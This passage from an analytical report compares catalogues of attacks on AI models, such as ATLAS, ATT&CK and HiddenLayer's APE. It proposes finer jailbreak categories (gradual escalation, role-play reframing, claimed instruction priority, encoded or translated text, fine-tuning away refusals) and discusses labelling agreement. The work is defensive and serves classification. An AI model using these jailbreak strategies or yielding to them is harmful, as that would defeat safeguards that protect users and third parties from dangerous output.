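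APE has four layers. Prompts are the texts themselves. Techniques are patterns that recur in many prompts, and tactics group the techniques that exploit a similar mechanism. Objectives describe what the attacker wants. Parker and colleagues separated them from the other three layers because an analyst can see a technique in the text but usually has to infer the objective.

APE's use of "tactic" conflicts with that of ATT&CK and ATLAS, where a tactic is the attacker's immediate goal. APE calls a goal an objective and lists "Context Manipulation" as a tactic. A crosswalk between the catalogues therefore has to match APE's objectives, not its tactics, with ATLAS's tactics.

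The example jailbreak fits APE better than any other maintained list. The rare language fits Translated Language, the story fits role-playing or perhaps Pretexting, and the gradual approach fits Crescendo, the name for attacks that escalate over several turns. An analyst can record all three. The story's category is unclear because *Updating HiddenLayer’s APE Taxonomy* (Lu, 2026) defines Pretexting as inventing a scenario, justification or "role-based context" to make a request look legitimate, which is hard to distinguish from role-playing. Parker and colleagues accepted from the start that categories may overlap.

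APE allows for the possibility that an innocent prompt may use a listed technique and that a malicious one may use none. In a dispute like the one over Fable 5, an analyst using APE could therefore record the help that the model gave without having to find a trick in the wording. But APE describes prompts, so it doesn't cover attacks that change the weights of a downloaded model.

In June 2026 Lu announced a thorough revision. He found that the nine objectives in the original flat list were different kinds of thing. For example, "input or output filter evasion" and "alignment bypass or jailbreak" are usually steps towards some other goal. The new version groups objectives under confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three properties that security staff traditionally protect. Jailbreaking is no longer an objective. The closest replacement is Content Policy Violation, under integrity,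 with subtypes such as offensive cyber assistance, phishing and self-harm.

This change is consistent with the argument for recording harm separately from method. It also leaves users of the taxonomy to settle the hardest question, which is what counts as a violation. Lu points out that this depends on the policy of the system under attack, so two companies could label the same model answer differently.

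The techniques changed too:

| Change in 2026 | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Added | Pretexting, Refusal Hijacking, Safety / Judge Model Manipulation |
| Removed as separate techniques | ASCII-Art, Zero-Shot Prompting, Overflow-Induced Amnesia, Attack Concatenation |
| Moved under another technique | Language Blindspotting, Unspeakable Tokens, Repeating Output |
| Renamed | Templating (now Response Priming), Crescendo Attacks (now Crescendo) |

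Lu removed Zero-Shot Prompting because it was too broad and overlapped with ordinary prompting. This was sensible, since almost any request without examples would have qualified. But twelve changes in one revision cause problems for anyone who had already labelled cases. Readers can compare a report filed under Templating with one filed under Response Priming only if they know about the change. ATT&CK avoids this problem by using permanent numbers.

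HiddenLayer's *About the APE Taxonomy* describes how the company's red team uses the list to plan tests and write up findings, and the data is in a public repository. The structure it describes has no layer for defences. APE has detail that ATLAS lacks, but it doesn't have ATLAS's numbers and links.

### Lists from other security companies

Palo Alto Networks, another security company, has produced two lists that sort attacks in opposite ways. One of them, *New Frontier of GenAI Threats*, groups more than 30 techniques by impact, on the grounds that techniques change over time and most practitioners care more about the consequences. Unit 42, the company's research team, says the categories include guardrail bypass, information leakage and goal hijacking, and that some of the attacks succeeded up to 88% of the time against certain models.

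The argument about changing techniques is fair, and HiddenLayer's revision supports it. But these categories would be of little use in a catalogue of jailbreaks, because nearly every entry would be a guardrail bypass. Bypassing a guardrail is also a means to an end, which is why HiddenLayer dropped the equivalent objective.

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), also from Palo Alto Networks, sorts attacks by target and technique instead. Its grid has four targets and six kinds of technique, and draws on STRIDE, an older scheme for analysing threats to software. The grid is divided into 507 classes of attack on models in use. Of these, 401 contain attacks from 932 research papers published between 2023 and 2026. The other 106, about a fifth, come from reasoning about what an attacker could do.

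Iyer and colleagues built the grid to check whether existing benchmarks together cover the possible attacks. Empty classes help by showing where nobody has tested. An analyst labelling incidents would have more trouble with 507 classes, many of which would rarely or never occur. MLCommons also designed its taxonomy around a benchmark, so both classifications mainly serve evaluators.

### Attacks on a model and attacks with a model

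Some lists combine attacks on AI with attacks that use AI. *A double-edged bleeding edge*, a working taxonomy from the British security company Sophos, covers both. ATLAS does too, since it includes techniques for generating deepfakes and malicious commands. Such a list may suit a security company that tracks all "AI threats", but anyone who counts its entries will count deepfake scams together with jailbreaks.

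A large Anthropic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), shows how different the two subjects are. It examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because they had enough detail to map. The researchers summarised what each user had done and assigned ATT&CK techniques to the actions. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 different techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics that ATT&CK had at the time.

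The most common technique was Develop Capabilities, which 574 of the accounts (69%) used, mostly to write malware. Only 54 accounts used the model for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network. They averaged a risk score of 56.4 on Anthropic's scale from 0 to 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. These figures are useful to a company defending its network.

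The mapping does not record how these people got the model to help them. An account labelled Malware Development could belong to someone who used a role-play trick, someone who pretended to be a security tester, or someone whose plain request the model answered. ATT&CK gives all three the same label because the label describes what the user did to a third party. An engineer at Anthropic improving the filters would need a second label for how the user got past the safeguards.

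Terms shared between catalogues can even mislead readers. Guru and colleagues found Defense Evasion, which in ATT&CK means avoiding the victim's security measures, in the activity of 84.4% of the accounts. In ATLAS, the tactic with the same name includes jailbreaks. A reader who combined the two catalogues could wrongly conclude that 84.4% of the banned users had jailbroken Claude.

ATT&CK also had no way to record part of what Guru and colleagues wanted to describe. The group behind a spying campaign that Anthropic had disrupted in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk users did. The group stood out because it let an AI agent link the steps and make decisions on its own, and ATT&CK had no technique number for that. Anthropic began talks with MITRE about the gap. In October 2026 MITRE added AI-focused and AI-enabled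 techniques in version 20, but ATT&CK is still a catalogue of intrusions.

A report can use both kinds of label, so neither catalogue has to include the other's entries. If someone jailbreaks a model and has it write commands for a break-in, an analyst can record AML.T0054 from ATLAS for the jailbreak and an ATT&CK technique for the break-in.

### The lists compared

| List | Scope | Entries for jailbreaks | Definition of a jailbreak | Links to defences | Identifiers and format |
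|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's ATLAS | Attacks on AI of every kind, and some that use AI | One technique, overlapping with injection and obfuscation | Getting round safety behaviour or guardrails, through prompts or changes to the model | At least four mitigations, mostly described in general terms | Permanent numbers, structured data file |
| NIST's AI 100-2 | Attacks on predictive and generative AI | Several classes in different parts | An attack by the system's main user to get round its restrictions | Described in the text | Identifiers for attack classes, document |
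| OWASP's Top 10 (2025) | Ten risks for applications built on language models | Part of one entry | A form of prompt injection | A general list of measures | Numbers that change with the ranking, document |
| CWE | Flaws in software and hardware | None, but two entries cover related weaknesses | None | Advice on individual weaknesses | Permanent numbers, structured data file |
| HiddenLayer's APE | Prompt attacks on generative AI | More than a dozen prompting techniques | No longer a class of its own | No layer for defences | Named techniques, public repository |

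ATLAS is the best starting point for a shared catalogue because it already has permanent numbers, usable data and a connection to ATT&CK. HiddenLayer's techniques could supply much of the missing detail, but its proposal to place them under prompt injection would not work well in ATLAS. Each ATLAS sub-technique has only one parent, whose number is part of its own, but a translated request can be a jailbreak, an injection or both. Recording the form of the input on a separate axis would avoid this problem, since an analyst could add "rare language" to either technique. Whether ATLAS should also split the jailbreak entry depends on how detailed the catalogue should be.

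None of the five lists has a field for which safeguard failed, so even if someone merged them, a developer could not use the labels to decide which layer to repair.

The lists also concentrate on what an attacker writes to a model and include little about how the attacker avoids the company's monitoring. A person who spreads a task over several accounts may never send a suspicious message. ATLAS mentions switching accounts, but only as a way to get around request limits. APE covers prompts and sequences of prompts.

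The lists of attacks also handle combinations poorly. None has an equivalent of CWE's composites for a jailbreak that works only when a story, a rare language and a slow approach are used together.

Finally, the lists do not specify what a model is meant to withhold. ATLAS's definition refers to the model's intended behaviour and HiddenLayer's to the system's policy, but neither has a rule for help that a filter blocks only as a precaution. Under either definition, Anthropic and the security expert Katie Moussouris could still disagree about whether the Amazon researchers had jailbroken Fable 5.

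## Setting the level of detail

ATLAS has one entry for all jailbreaks, while Iyer and colleagues divided attacks on models into 507 classes. A shared catalogue needs a level of detail between the two. CWE has four levels of detail, and ATT&CK has two for methods of attack: techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE has published the tests it uses to decide whether a method gets its own entry in ATT&CK.

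### Too broad and too narrow

A broad class hides differences that matter to a defender. ATT&CK's early entry for Process Injection covered many ways of executing malicious code inside a running program. A company with a rule for one of these could mark the entry as covered and still miss an intruder who used another. The jailbreak entry in ATLAS, AML.T0054, has the same problem, because a developer who has tested only role-play can truthfully report having tested the entry.

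Some classes are so broad that they include normal behaviour. ATT&CK once had a technique called Commonly Used Port, for intruders who communicate through the same channels as everyone else. MITRE removed it in 2020 because it was redundant and described most of the harmless traffic on a network.

Narrow classes take a lot of work to maintain because each needs a definition, examples and advice on defence that someone has to keep up to date. A class built around a single trick loses its purpose when the trick stops working. Narrow classes also resemble one another closely, so two analysts are more likely to put the same case in different classes.

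Narrow classes also leave little data in each class. Suppose a database receives 200 reports a year and each report gets one label. Ten classes would receive 20 reports each on average, which is enough to notice a large change from year to year. With 507 classes, at least 307 would receive none.

### Six tests for a separate entry

Strom and colleagues list six things that MITRE compares when it decides where a method belongs:

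- Objective: what the attacker achieves with the method.
- Actions: how the attacker carries it out, and whether something different triggers it even if the result is similar.
- Use: who uses it, and whether different groups use it differently.
- Requirements: what the attacker needs or affects, such as files or permissions, and how far this overlaps with similar methods.
- Detection: what a defender has to record in order to notice it.
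- Mitigations: what can prevent it, and whether the same measures work against similar methods.

MITRE weighs the answers together, without a points system. It can create a new technique, add a sub-technique to an existing one, or extend the description of an existing entry. If a method is not really different from an existing entry in how attackers carry it out or how defenders deal with it, MITRE normally just extends that entry's description. It also considers whether red teams and defenders would group the method with others, and whether a separate entry would help the catalogue's users.

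Two of the six tests concern defences. Sorting jailbreaks by the defence that stops them is a bad idea, but MITRE uses defences only to decide where to draw a line between two entries. The definitions still describe what the attacker does, so a company that replaces a filter does not have to relabel its old cases.

### Process injection and SQL injection

Strom and colleagues apply their method to two examples and reach opposite results. The table arranges their observations by test.

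| Test | Process injection | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Hiding malicious code, or gaining the permissions of the program that runs it | Mostly breaking into a public web server or database |
| Actions | The attacker's program gets access to a harmless one, loads code into it and makes it run the code | The attacker sends input that the database runs as a command, usually with an automated tool |
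| Use | Many groups, and many kinds of malware | Known against public servers, with little data on use inside networks |
| Requirements | A running program to enter; some variants also need a file on the disk | A badly designed web application, in any programming language |
| Detection | Live records of how programs interact | Network traffic and the logs of the website and database, for all variants |
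| Mitigations | Difficult, because legitimate software does the same thing | Secure programming prevents a large share of cases |

Process injection became a technique because it loads code into a live program, whereas related methods usually leave a new program file or a changed setting, which gives defenders other chances to notice them. Its variants also differ enough from each other to be sub-techniques. MITRE's release notes for July 2020 list eleven, of which three had been separate techniques and eight were drawn from the old description of process injection.

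SQL injection, by contrast, remained part of the technique Exploit Public-Facing Application. Although it is very common, it did not get its own entry, because defenders deal with its variants in much the same way.

The similarity between the variants is a good reason not to divide SQL injection further, but it does not show that SQL injection should have no entry. Safe database commands prevent SQL injection and do nothing against many other attacks on public websites, so the mitigation test would support a sub-technique. The decision to leave it out is easier to defend by considering what ATT&CK's users need. A team watching a network mainly needs to know that someone is attacking the web server, while a programmer repairing the flaw can look it up in CWE.

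Anyone dividing the jailbreak entry therefore has to decide whether each strategy differs enough from similar ones to need its own entry, and whether its variants differ enough to need separate entries.

### The 2020 restructuring

ATT&CK originally had only one level below its tactics, so every method became a technique, whether it was broad or narrow. In 2019, when the catalogue had 244 techniques, the security software company Tripwire complained about the resulting "unevenness of abstraction". Masquerading was a single technique that covered many different ways to make malicious files look legitimate, while targeted phishing was split into three techniques, depending on whether the bait was an attachment, a link or a message through another service. PowerShell, a scripting tool for Windows, was a separate technique from Scripting instead of part of it. Tripwire concluded that MITRE was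 adding techniques ad hoc.

Strom and colleagues at MITRE also saw the imbalance as a problem, because it had made the catalogue hard to display and the purpose of some techniques hard to understand. They wanted fewer techniques, of more similar breadth, and a lower level where MITRE could add detail without changing the techniques each time.

| Version of ATT&CK for enterprise systems | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
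|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 266 | None |
| Trial version, March 2020 | 156 | 260 |
| Official version, July 2020 | 156 | 272 |
| Version 20, October 2026 | 227 | 479 |

Some accounts of the change give 260 sub-techniques and others 272. Reiber, Kennedy and Peris, from the security testing company AttackIQ, reported 260 the day before the official release. That was the number in MITRE's notes on the trial version, and MITRE added twelve more sub-techniques before July.

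Tripwire's *MITRE ATT&CK July 2020 Update* (2020) explains that an old technique could stay a technique, become a sub-technique, merge with another entry or disappear. For example, the new technique Hijack Execution Flow has eleven sub-techniques, several of which used to be narrow techniques of their own. MITRE merged two old techniques about Windows services into one sub-technique. It also split up some descriptions, giving Brute Force separate entries for guessing and cracking passwords.

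MITRE gave a short reason for each new entry, but not all of the reasons match the six tests. It divided Account Discovery into local, domain and cloud accounts "for parity with Create Account", a technique already divided that way. The consistency makes the catalogue easier to learn, but it is not evidence that a defender needs all three entries. The makers of a jailbreak catalogue will also be tempted to add entries just to complete a pattern.

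Two rules for sub-techniques matter for jailbreaks. Each sub-technique has only one parent technique, because MITRE expected multiple parents to make the catalogue too complicated to maintain. Analysts record each case at the most precise level the evidence supports. For example, a case of process injection goes under the technique if the variant is unknown, and under only the sub-technique if it is known.

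### The cost of changing and what stayed uneven

Companies that had built ATT&CK into their products had to relabel their work. In *Remapping Red Canary with ATT&CK sub-techniques*, Donohue, Nickels and Graeber describe how the security company Red Canary did this for more than 1,000 detection rules and hundreds of attack tests. MITRE supplied a machine-readable table that matched old entries with new ones. A script could convert a label if the old technique had exactly one successor. Otherwise, someone had to read the rule or test and decide which sub-technique it belonged to.

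Red Canary considered giving the job to a few people, which would have made the labels more consistent, but spread it across three departments to save time. The review also uncovered duplicate tests and old mistakes, and it left the labels more consistent than before. The company did not convert its earlier publications, so readers still have to know which version of ATT&CK each one uses. Donohue and colleagues strongly approve of sub-techniques. Their view is not fully independent, because Nickels had co-written MITRE's design paper, but their account of the work is specific and includes the difficulties.

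The new structure did not make all techniques equally broad. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that some, such as Two-Factor Authentication Interception, have no natural subdivisions, while Process Injection has eleven. Technique counts can therefore be misleading. MorganFranklin, a consultancy, compared Initial Access, which had nine techniques, with Execution, which had ten. Initial Access had 16 sub-techniques and Execution had 23, so a company that planned by technique count would underestimate how much more work Execution takes to cover.

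Tripwire, which had been critical in 2019, called sub-techniques a natural solution. It expected the transition to be "a bit painful" for most organisations but worth the effort. Donohue and colleagues found that people still interpreted techniques differently and called mapping "an art, not a science". Virkud and colleagues later found that makers of detection products rarely used sub-techniques as labels, so the extra detail was not automatically used in daily work.

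MITRE was still making its levels of detail more consistent in 2026. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) reports that Impersonation and Email Spoofing became sub-techniques of a new technique, Social Engineering. In the same release, MITRE introduced sub-techniques to its catalogue for industrial control systems, replacing nine older entries. For instance, Default Credentials and Hardcoded Credentials, which both concern passwords that come with a device, moved under a new technique, Insecure Credentials.

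The sub-technique level has worked as MITRE intended. Between July 2020 and October 2026, the enterprise catalogue gained 71 techniques and 207 sub-techniques, so MITRE put most of the new detail at the lower level, where it disturbed the existing labels least.

### The tests applied to jailbreaks

The jailbreak entry in ATLAS describes nine strategies for writing prompts, as well as automatic search and changes to the model itself. Two of the six tests, objective and use, do little to separate these methods. The objective is always to get output that the model should withhold. MITRE grades the entry "Realized", the highest of three grades, for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. But the grade applies to the whole entry, and ten of its fourteen references are research papers, so a reader cannot tell from the entry which strategies criminals use and which are known only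 from experiments.

The other four tests clearly separate some strategies. The answers below on detection and mitigation are inferences from how the attacks work, and a developer could check them by experiment.

The case for a separate category is strongest for attacks that change the model, because all four tests support it. These attacks alter the model's weights or training instead of the prompt, so a filter that looks for suspicious prompts can't detect them.

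This group also needs to be divided by whether the attacker uses a developer's fine-tuning service or has a copy of the weights. A developer that runs the service can inspect the attacker's training data, test the resulting model and refuse to run it. If the attacker has the weights, the developer has to act before publishing them, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of the model's original training data. ATLAS mentions only open models and full access to the model, so it is unclear whether its current entry covers fine-tuning services.

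Escalation over many turns should have its own entry because its actions, detection and mitigations all differ from those for a single message. A filter that reads one message at a time may find nothing wrong with any step, so the defender has to examine the whole conversation. The defender also has to train the model to stop even after it has answered related questions.

**Obfuscation.** ATLAS groups codes, translation and euphemisms as one strategy, but defenders detect them in different ways. A program can recognise and decode a standard encoding such as Base64 before the filter reads the text. For translated text, the filter and the safety training have to work in the language the attacker chose. A euphemism contains nothing to decode, so the defender has to work out what the words refer to. Encoded text and translated text should therefore be separate entries, while euphemisms fit better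 with other requests that hide their purpose.

Both entries would belong under LLM Prompt Obfuscation, AML.T0068, which already covers encodings in prompt injections. MITRE would have to extend that technique's description to jailbreaks and remove the overlapping strategy from AML.T0054. Analysts would then have only one place to record an encoding, and each entry would have only one parent, as the rule requires.

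Role-play and fiction can probably share one category. In both, the attacker supplies a setting in which the forbidden content seems appropriate, and many attacks combine a story with a character. A word filter will not reliably recognise either. The defender has to judge whether the answer would be harmful outside the story, and can do this the same way whether the model is asked to play a chemist or to write a novel about one. A character can last for a whole conversation while a story may surround only one request, but this difference seems too small to justify separate defences.

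The merged entry could also include the strategy of asking for analysis or examples that implicitly contain the forbidden material. ATLAS already lists an "educational scenario" under fiction, so the border between these strategies is unclear. False claims about the user's own identity should stay outside the merged entry, because a company can check who its customers are. None of the nine strategies clearly covers such claims.

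The remaining four strategies can be merged into two pairs. Telling the model to ignore its instructions and presenting compliance as necessary for a more important task are both claims about which instructions come first. A developer can respond to both by training the model to give its own rules priority. Demanding a strict output format and adding words of agreement both steer the form of the answer so that a refusal no longer fits. For this pair, checking the answer is likely to help more than checking the request. These two mergers are less certain than the one between role-play and fiction, because a demand for a format is often innocent and a filter may have trouble reading an unusual format.

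**Automatic search.** If a program that searches for jailbreaks writes an ordinary role-play prompt, that prompt belongs with other role-play. A separate field can record how the attacker produced it. Some programs, such as GCG, instead produce strings of apparently meaningless characters. These may deserve their own entry because software can detect them by measuring how unlike normal writing a text is, a method that does not work against a well-written story.

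ATLAS offers an imperfect precedent for dividing attacks by access. Its technique for crafting data that misleads predictive AI, such as image classifiers, has five sub-techniques. Three are automated methods that differ in how much access the attacker has to the target model. The other two are changing the data by hand and inserting a trigger for a hidden fault that the attacker has planted in the model. An attacker who changes data by hand also has some level of access, so the list mixes access with method. Jailbreak entries should avoid mixing the two.

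### A draft of the entries

Applying the tests in this way gives seven sub-techniques for prompts and one new technique for modified models.

| Draft entry | Strategies from ATLAS | What sets it apart | Place in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual escalation | Escalation over several turns | The defender has to examine the whole conversation | Under LLM Jailbreak |
| Reframed request | Role-play, fiction, implicit requests, euphemisms | The defender has to judge the real use of the answer | Under LLM Jailbreak |
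| Claimed priority | Overriding instructions, a more important task | The attacker disputes which instructions come first | Under LLM Jailbreak |
| Imposed answer form | Strict formats, words of agreement | The attacker leaves no natural place for a refusal | Under LLM Jailbreak |
| Meaningless strings | Some automatic search | Software can recognise that the text is abnormal | Under LLM Jailbreak |
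| Encoded text | Codes | A program has to decode the text before a filter can read it | Under LLM Prompt Obfuscation |
| Translated text | Translation | Filters and safety training have to cover the language | Under LLM Prompt Obfuscation |
| Modified model | Changes to weights or safety mechanisms | The attacker needs control over the weights or the training | New technique, with sub-techniques for fine-tuning services and for copies of the weights |

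The jailbreak that combined several turns, a story and a rare language would get three labels: gradual escalation, reframed request and translated text. An engineer searching for rare-language attacks could then find it.

A catalogue with separate axes could use the same entries. Gradual escalation would go on the delivery axis and modified model on the access axis, while the other six entries describe the form of the text or of the answer. Specific versions of a method, such as a particular cipher, would appear only as examples in the method's description.

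ATLAS already covers poisoned models, so MITRE would also have to distinguish modified models from them. Someone who poisons a model usually tampers with one that other people will use, while someone who removes a model's refusals may be its only user.

### The case for leaving the entry whole

Much of the reasoning that kept SQL injection out of ATT&CK applies to jailbreaks. All the prompt strategies have the same objective, and the most general defences do not depend on the strategy. An output filter checks the answer for dangerous instructions, so it can block them whether the attacker used a story, a foreign language or a series of twenty questions. If developers come to rely mainly on such filters, differences between the prompts will matter much less to them. ATLAS links jailbreaks to broad measures such as guardrails and safety training.

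The draft labels might also do little to distinguish one case from another. Zhou and colleagues found that most published attacks exploit several weaknesses at once, and real attackers can combine strategies freely. If almost every case received three or four labels, counting them would show little about how cases differ. HiddenLayer made twelve changes to its list in a single revision, which suggests that attackers also change their methods quickly. MITRE might have to reorganise the new entries soon after publishing them, and every user would then have to relabel old cases, as Red Canary did.

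These are good arguments against many narrow entries, but they fail for modified models, since an attacker with a copy of the weights can run the model without an output filter. They also depend on one filter working about equally well against every kind of prompt. Anthropic had to train a classifier against one particular technique for Fable 5, which suggests otherwise. This is a single example, and Anthropic has not shown that the technique corresponds to one of the draft entries.

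A developer could test the assumption by training a filter on all the draft classes except one and measuring how well it stops attacks from the missing class. If the filter does as well on that class as on the others, the class doesn't need a separate entry for detection purposes. If it does much worse, a developer who saw only the label AML.T0054 would not know that the filter is weak against that class.

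Until someone has run such tests, MITRE could start with the four entries that differ most clearly: modified model, gradual escalation, encoded text and translated text. The other four could stay in the description of LLM Jailbreak. This would take much less work than the restructuring of 2020, because AML.T0054 would keep its number and most old labels would remain correct, if imprecise. Analysts could also keep using it for reports that omit how the attacker succeeded. They would have to relabel only the cases that involved a modified model or relied entirely on encoding or translation.

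## Writing definitions that people apply alike

Each draft entry for a jailbreak has a name and a phrase saying what distinguishes it. That is enough to debate whether the entry should exist, but analysts at two companies could still apply it differently. One might record gradual escalation for every long conversation, and the other only when the user asks for a little more in each message. Their counts would then differ even if they received identical reports.

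### The parts of an entry

*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how MLCommons wrote the entries of its taxonomy. Every class has a short definition based on what a reader can see in the prompt. Wherever a class divides, an "axis sentence" states the one cue that decides between the branches. The most specific classes also have inclusion and exclusion cues, with at least one real example. When an attack seemed to fit two classes, the team first tightened the definitions and changed the taxonomy's structure only if that failed.

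Damianakis and Psounis give each class a test that an annotator can apply to the text without guessing the attacker's intention. Annotators apply the tests in a fixed order, starting with hidden text, because they have to decode it before they can check anything else. Short rules resolve recurring confusions. For example, giving the model a character counts as scenario framing, but claiming a role for oneself counts as social engineering. Writing a request in a foreign language is obfuscation, while asking the model to translate something is not.

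The two teams treat combined attacks differently. MLCommons files each attack under its dominant mechanism and leaves out attacks without one. That works for a benchmark, whose makers choose which attacks to include, but an analyst has to classify every attack that comes in. Damianakis and Psounis label each stretch of text, so one attack can carry several labels. 0DIN's *Taxonomies Tab*, a guide to that organisation's jailbreak reports, also allows several labels per report. A shared catalogue should allow several labels per attack too, since most published jailbreaks combine methods.

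### A complete entry for gradual escalation

Neither scheme has a ready-made definition of escalation over many turns, so the entry below is a proposal. MLCommons excluded such attacks because they depend on the state of the conversation and on how the attacker adapts, which makes individual cases hard to label. Damianakis and Psounis label each turn separately.

| Part | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|
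| Definition | Within one conversation, an attacker approaches withheld help in steps and uses the model's earlier answers to ask for more. |
| Deciding feature | Over at least three of the attacker's messages, the requests come closer to the withheld help, and at least one later message builds on an answer the model gave. |
| Evidence | The whole conversation, with the numbers of the messages that show the steps. The entry applies whether or not the model finally gives the help. |
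| Excluded | Rewording one request until the model agrees; a direct request after a long, unrelated conversation; pieces of a single request that the model has to join; steps spread over several accounts. |
| Just inside | A user asks about the history of a forbidden subject, then about one case, then for practical details of the case the model described. |
| Just outside | A single message contains an invented conversation in which the model has supposedly given the first answers already. |
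| Rule for ties | If the case might only be a repeated request, compare the first and last relevant messages. Use this entry only if the last one asks for more. |
| Combined attacks | Add every other entry whose deciding feature appears in any message. A story that lasts for several messages without any escalation is only a reframed request. |

The minimum of three messages is a judgement, made because almost any follow-up question could qualify if the minimum were two. A trial might show that another number works better.

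The entry requires message numbers because people who know how a conversation ends can easily see a plan in its beginning. For *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025), human raters judged every turn of 2,177 attack dialogues, and the researchers told them the attacker's objective at the start. A rater who knows the objective may mark a harmless opening question as part of the attack, while an analyst who has only the transcript might not. Labels from the two therefore aren't comparable.

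### Measuring agreement

People are poorly placed to test definitions they wrote, because they already know what they meant. *Beyond Training* (2026) rated how ready various technical measures for AI governance were for use. Its reliability check used an engineer with no earlier involvement in the work, on the grounds that someone without the author's framing provides a stronger test.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes a labelling procedure that a catalogue's builders could copy. Five members of FAR.AI's red team independently labelled the same 10 model answers, discussed their disagreements and revised the instructions. They then divided 600 answers among themselves, and a second person labelled a fifth of those answers. The labellers were judging whether an attack had succeeded, but the same steps would work for assigning attacks to classes, preferably with labellers from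 outside the team that wrote the entries.

The simplest result is the percentage of cases on which two people agree. It is misleading, however, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

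Suppose Anna and Ben each sort 100 reports into two of the draft classes, reframed request and claimed priority, giving each report one label.

| | Ben: reframed request | Ben: claimed priority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: reframed request | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Anna: claimed priority | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Anna and Ben agreed on 40 + 30 = 70 of the 100 reports, so observed agreement is 0.70. Anna chose the first class 60% of the time and Ben 50%. If they had chosen at random in these proportions, they would have agreed on the first class in 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 of cases and on the second in 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. With only 100 reports, this is a rough estimate, and the true value could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.6.

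A score of 0.40 is too low for the builder to publish the two entries yet. The builder should first read the 30 reports on which Anna and Ben differed. Many may share one feature, such as a story in which the model plays a system without rules, and a new tie-breaking rule could settle those. If others contain too little information, the labellers need an "unknown" option. The builder should then repeat the test with new reports and new labellers, since Anna and Ben would remember the discussion.

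If kappa stays low after a revision or two, the builder should merge the classes. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) compared labels from fixed rules with labels from a language model for 2,573 plans that AI agents had written for bidding in auctions. Kappa was 0.36 with ten labels, 0.45 after two pairs of similar labels were merged, and 0.55 with a few broad labels. But merging loses detail. If reframed request and claimed priority were merged, an engineer could not search for either one separately.

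Any pass mark for agreement is a convention. Researchers often call values above 0.6 "substantial", and some aim for 0.7, which is a reasonable first target for each entry.

### When a case has several labels

Cohen's kappa assumes that each labeller gives one answer per case. If a case can have several labels, the builder can treat every entry as a separate yes-or-no question and calculate a kappa for each to find which definitions need work.

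Researchers often compare whole sets of labels using F1, which is twice the number of shared labels divided by the combined number of labels the two people gave. If Anna gives a case three labels and Ben gives it two of the same three, F1 is 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.8. F1 does not correct for chance, but it ignores labels that neither person chose, which matters for rare classes. Suppose Anna and Ben decide whether a class applies to each of 100 reports. They both say "no" for 90 and "yes" for two, and they disagree on the other eight, with each saying "yes" for four. They agree on 92% of the reports, but kappa is only 0.29 and F1 only 0.33.

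Krippendorff's alpha is the most suitable single measure of agreement across the whole catalogue. Like kappa, it corrects for chance agreement, but it also works with more than two labellers and can count overlapping sets of labels as partial agreement.

### Agreement on ATT&CK and CWE labels

Among studies of ATT&CK labelling, *AnnoCTR* (2024) comes close to testing agreement with someone outside the project. A second annotator, who had not worked on the first phase, labelled nine threat reports. The techniques the two annotators found in each report matched with an average F1 of only 54%. Nine reports is a small sample, but the result suggests that even trained people can find quite different techniques in the same report.

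Agreement is higher when the labellers work closely together. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers labelled 2,076 sentences from 83 incident reports, choosing from 211 techniques. They compared their labels on a sample of 195 sentences, relabelled 981 sentences where agreement had been low, and checked another 98. Mean kappa reached 0.68 over the 114 techniques they found, but 49 of these stayed below 0.7. About half of the techniques appeared five times or fewer, so one disagreement could change their kappa a lot.

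Two other studies report similar values. *CTI2TTP* (2026) gives an average kappa of 0.76 before the annotators resolved their disagreements. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers checked 147 existing ATT&CK labels, with a weighted kappa of 0.67. Judging a suggested label is easier than finding one among hundreds, so the second figure probably overstates how consistently people apply the definitions.

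The choice of measure can also hide disagreement. *CTI-HAL* (2025) reports an average alpha of 0.70 for two people mapping reports about one group of intruders. In one of these reports, the first person made 22 annotations and the second made 19. They marked only 11 passages in common and gave the same label to eight of those. The alpha for this report was about 0.65, which is consistent with eight matches out of 11, so it apparently leaves out the passages that only one person marked. An F1 that counted every annotation would be 2 × 8 ÷ (22 + 19) = 0.39. The two people disagreed more often about whether a passage described a technique than about which technique it described.

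Some disagreement over CWE labels has causes other than the definitions. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares the labels assigned by the NVD, the US vulnerability database, with those assigned by the organisations that issue CVE numbers. One of these organisations told the researchers that even vulnerabilities with identical descriptions may receive different CWE entries. The NVD also chooses from a narrower set of entries and sometimes has less information, which adds to the differences. A simple count of mismatches would therefore mix real disagreements with differences in the available labels and evidence.

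Comparing labels from an AI developer and an outside researcher would raise the same problem, because only the developer can see its filters' records. A fair test of the definitions would give both the same transcript and the same list of entries.

### Agreement on jailbreak classes

Published jailbreak taxonomies seldom report how well two people agree on an attack's class. The agreement figures in jailbreak research mostly concern whether the attack worked:

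- In *JailMeter* (2026), three people judged whether 100 model answers fully answered a harmful question. Their agreement was 0.86 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two labellers.
- *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) describes a set of 400 exchanges that three people had labelled as failed, partly successful or successful, with an alpha of 0.82.
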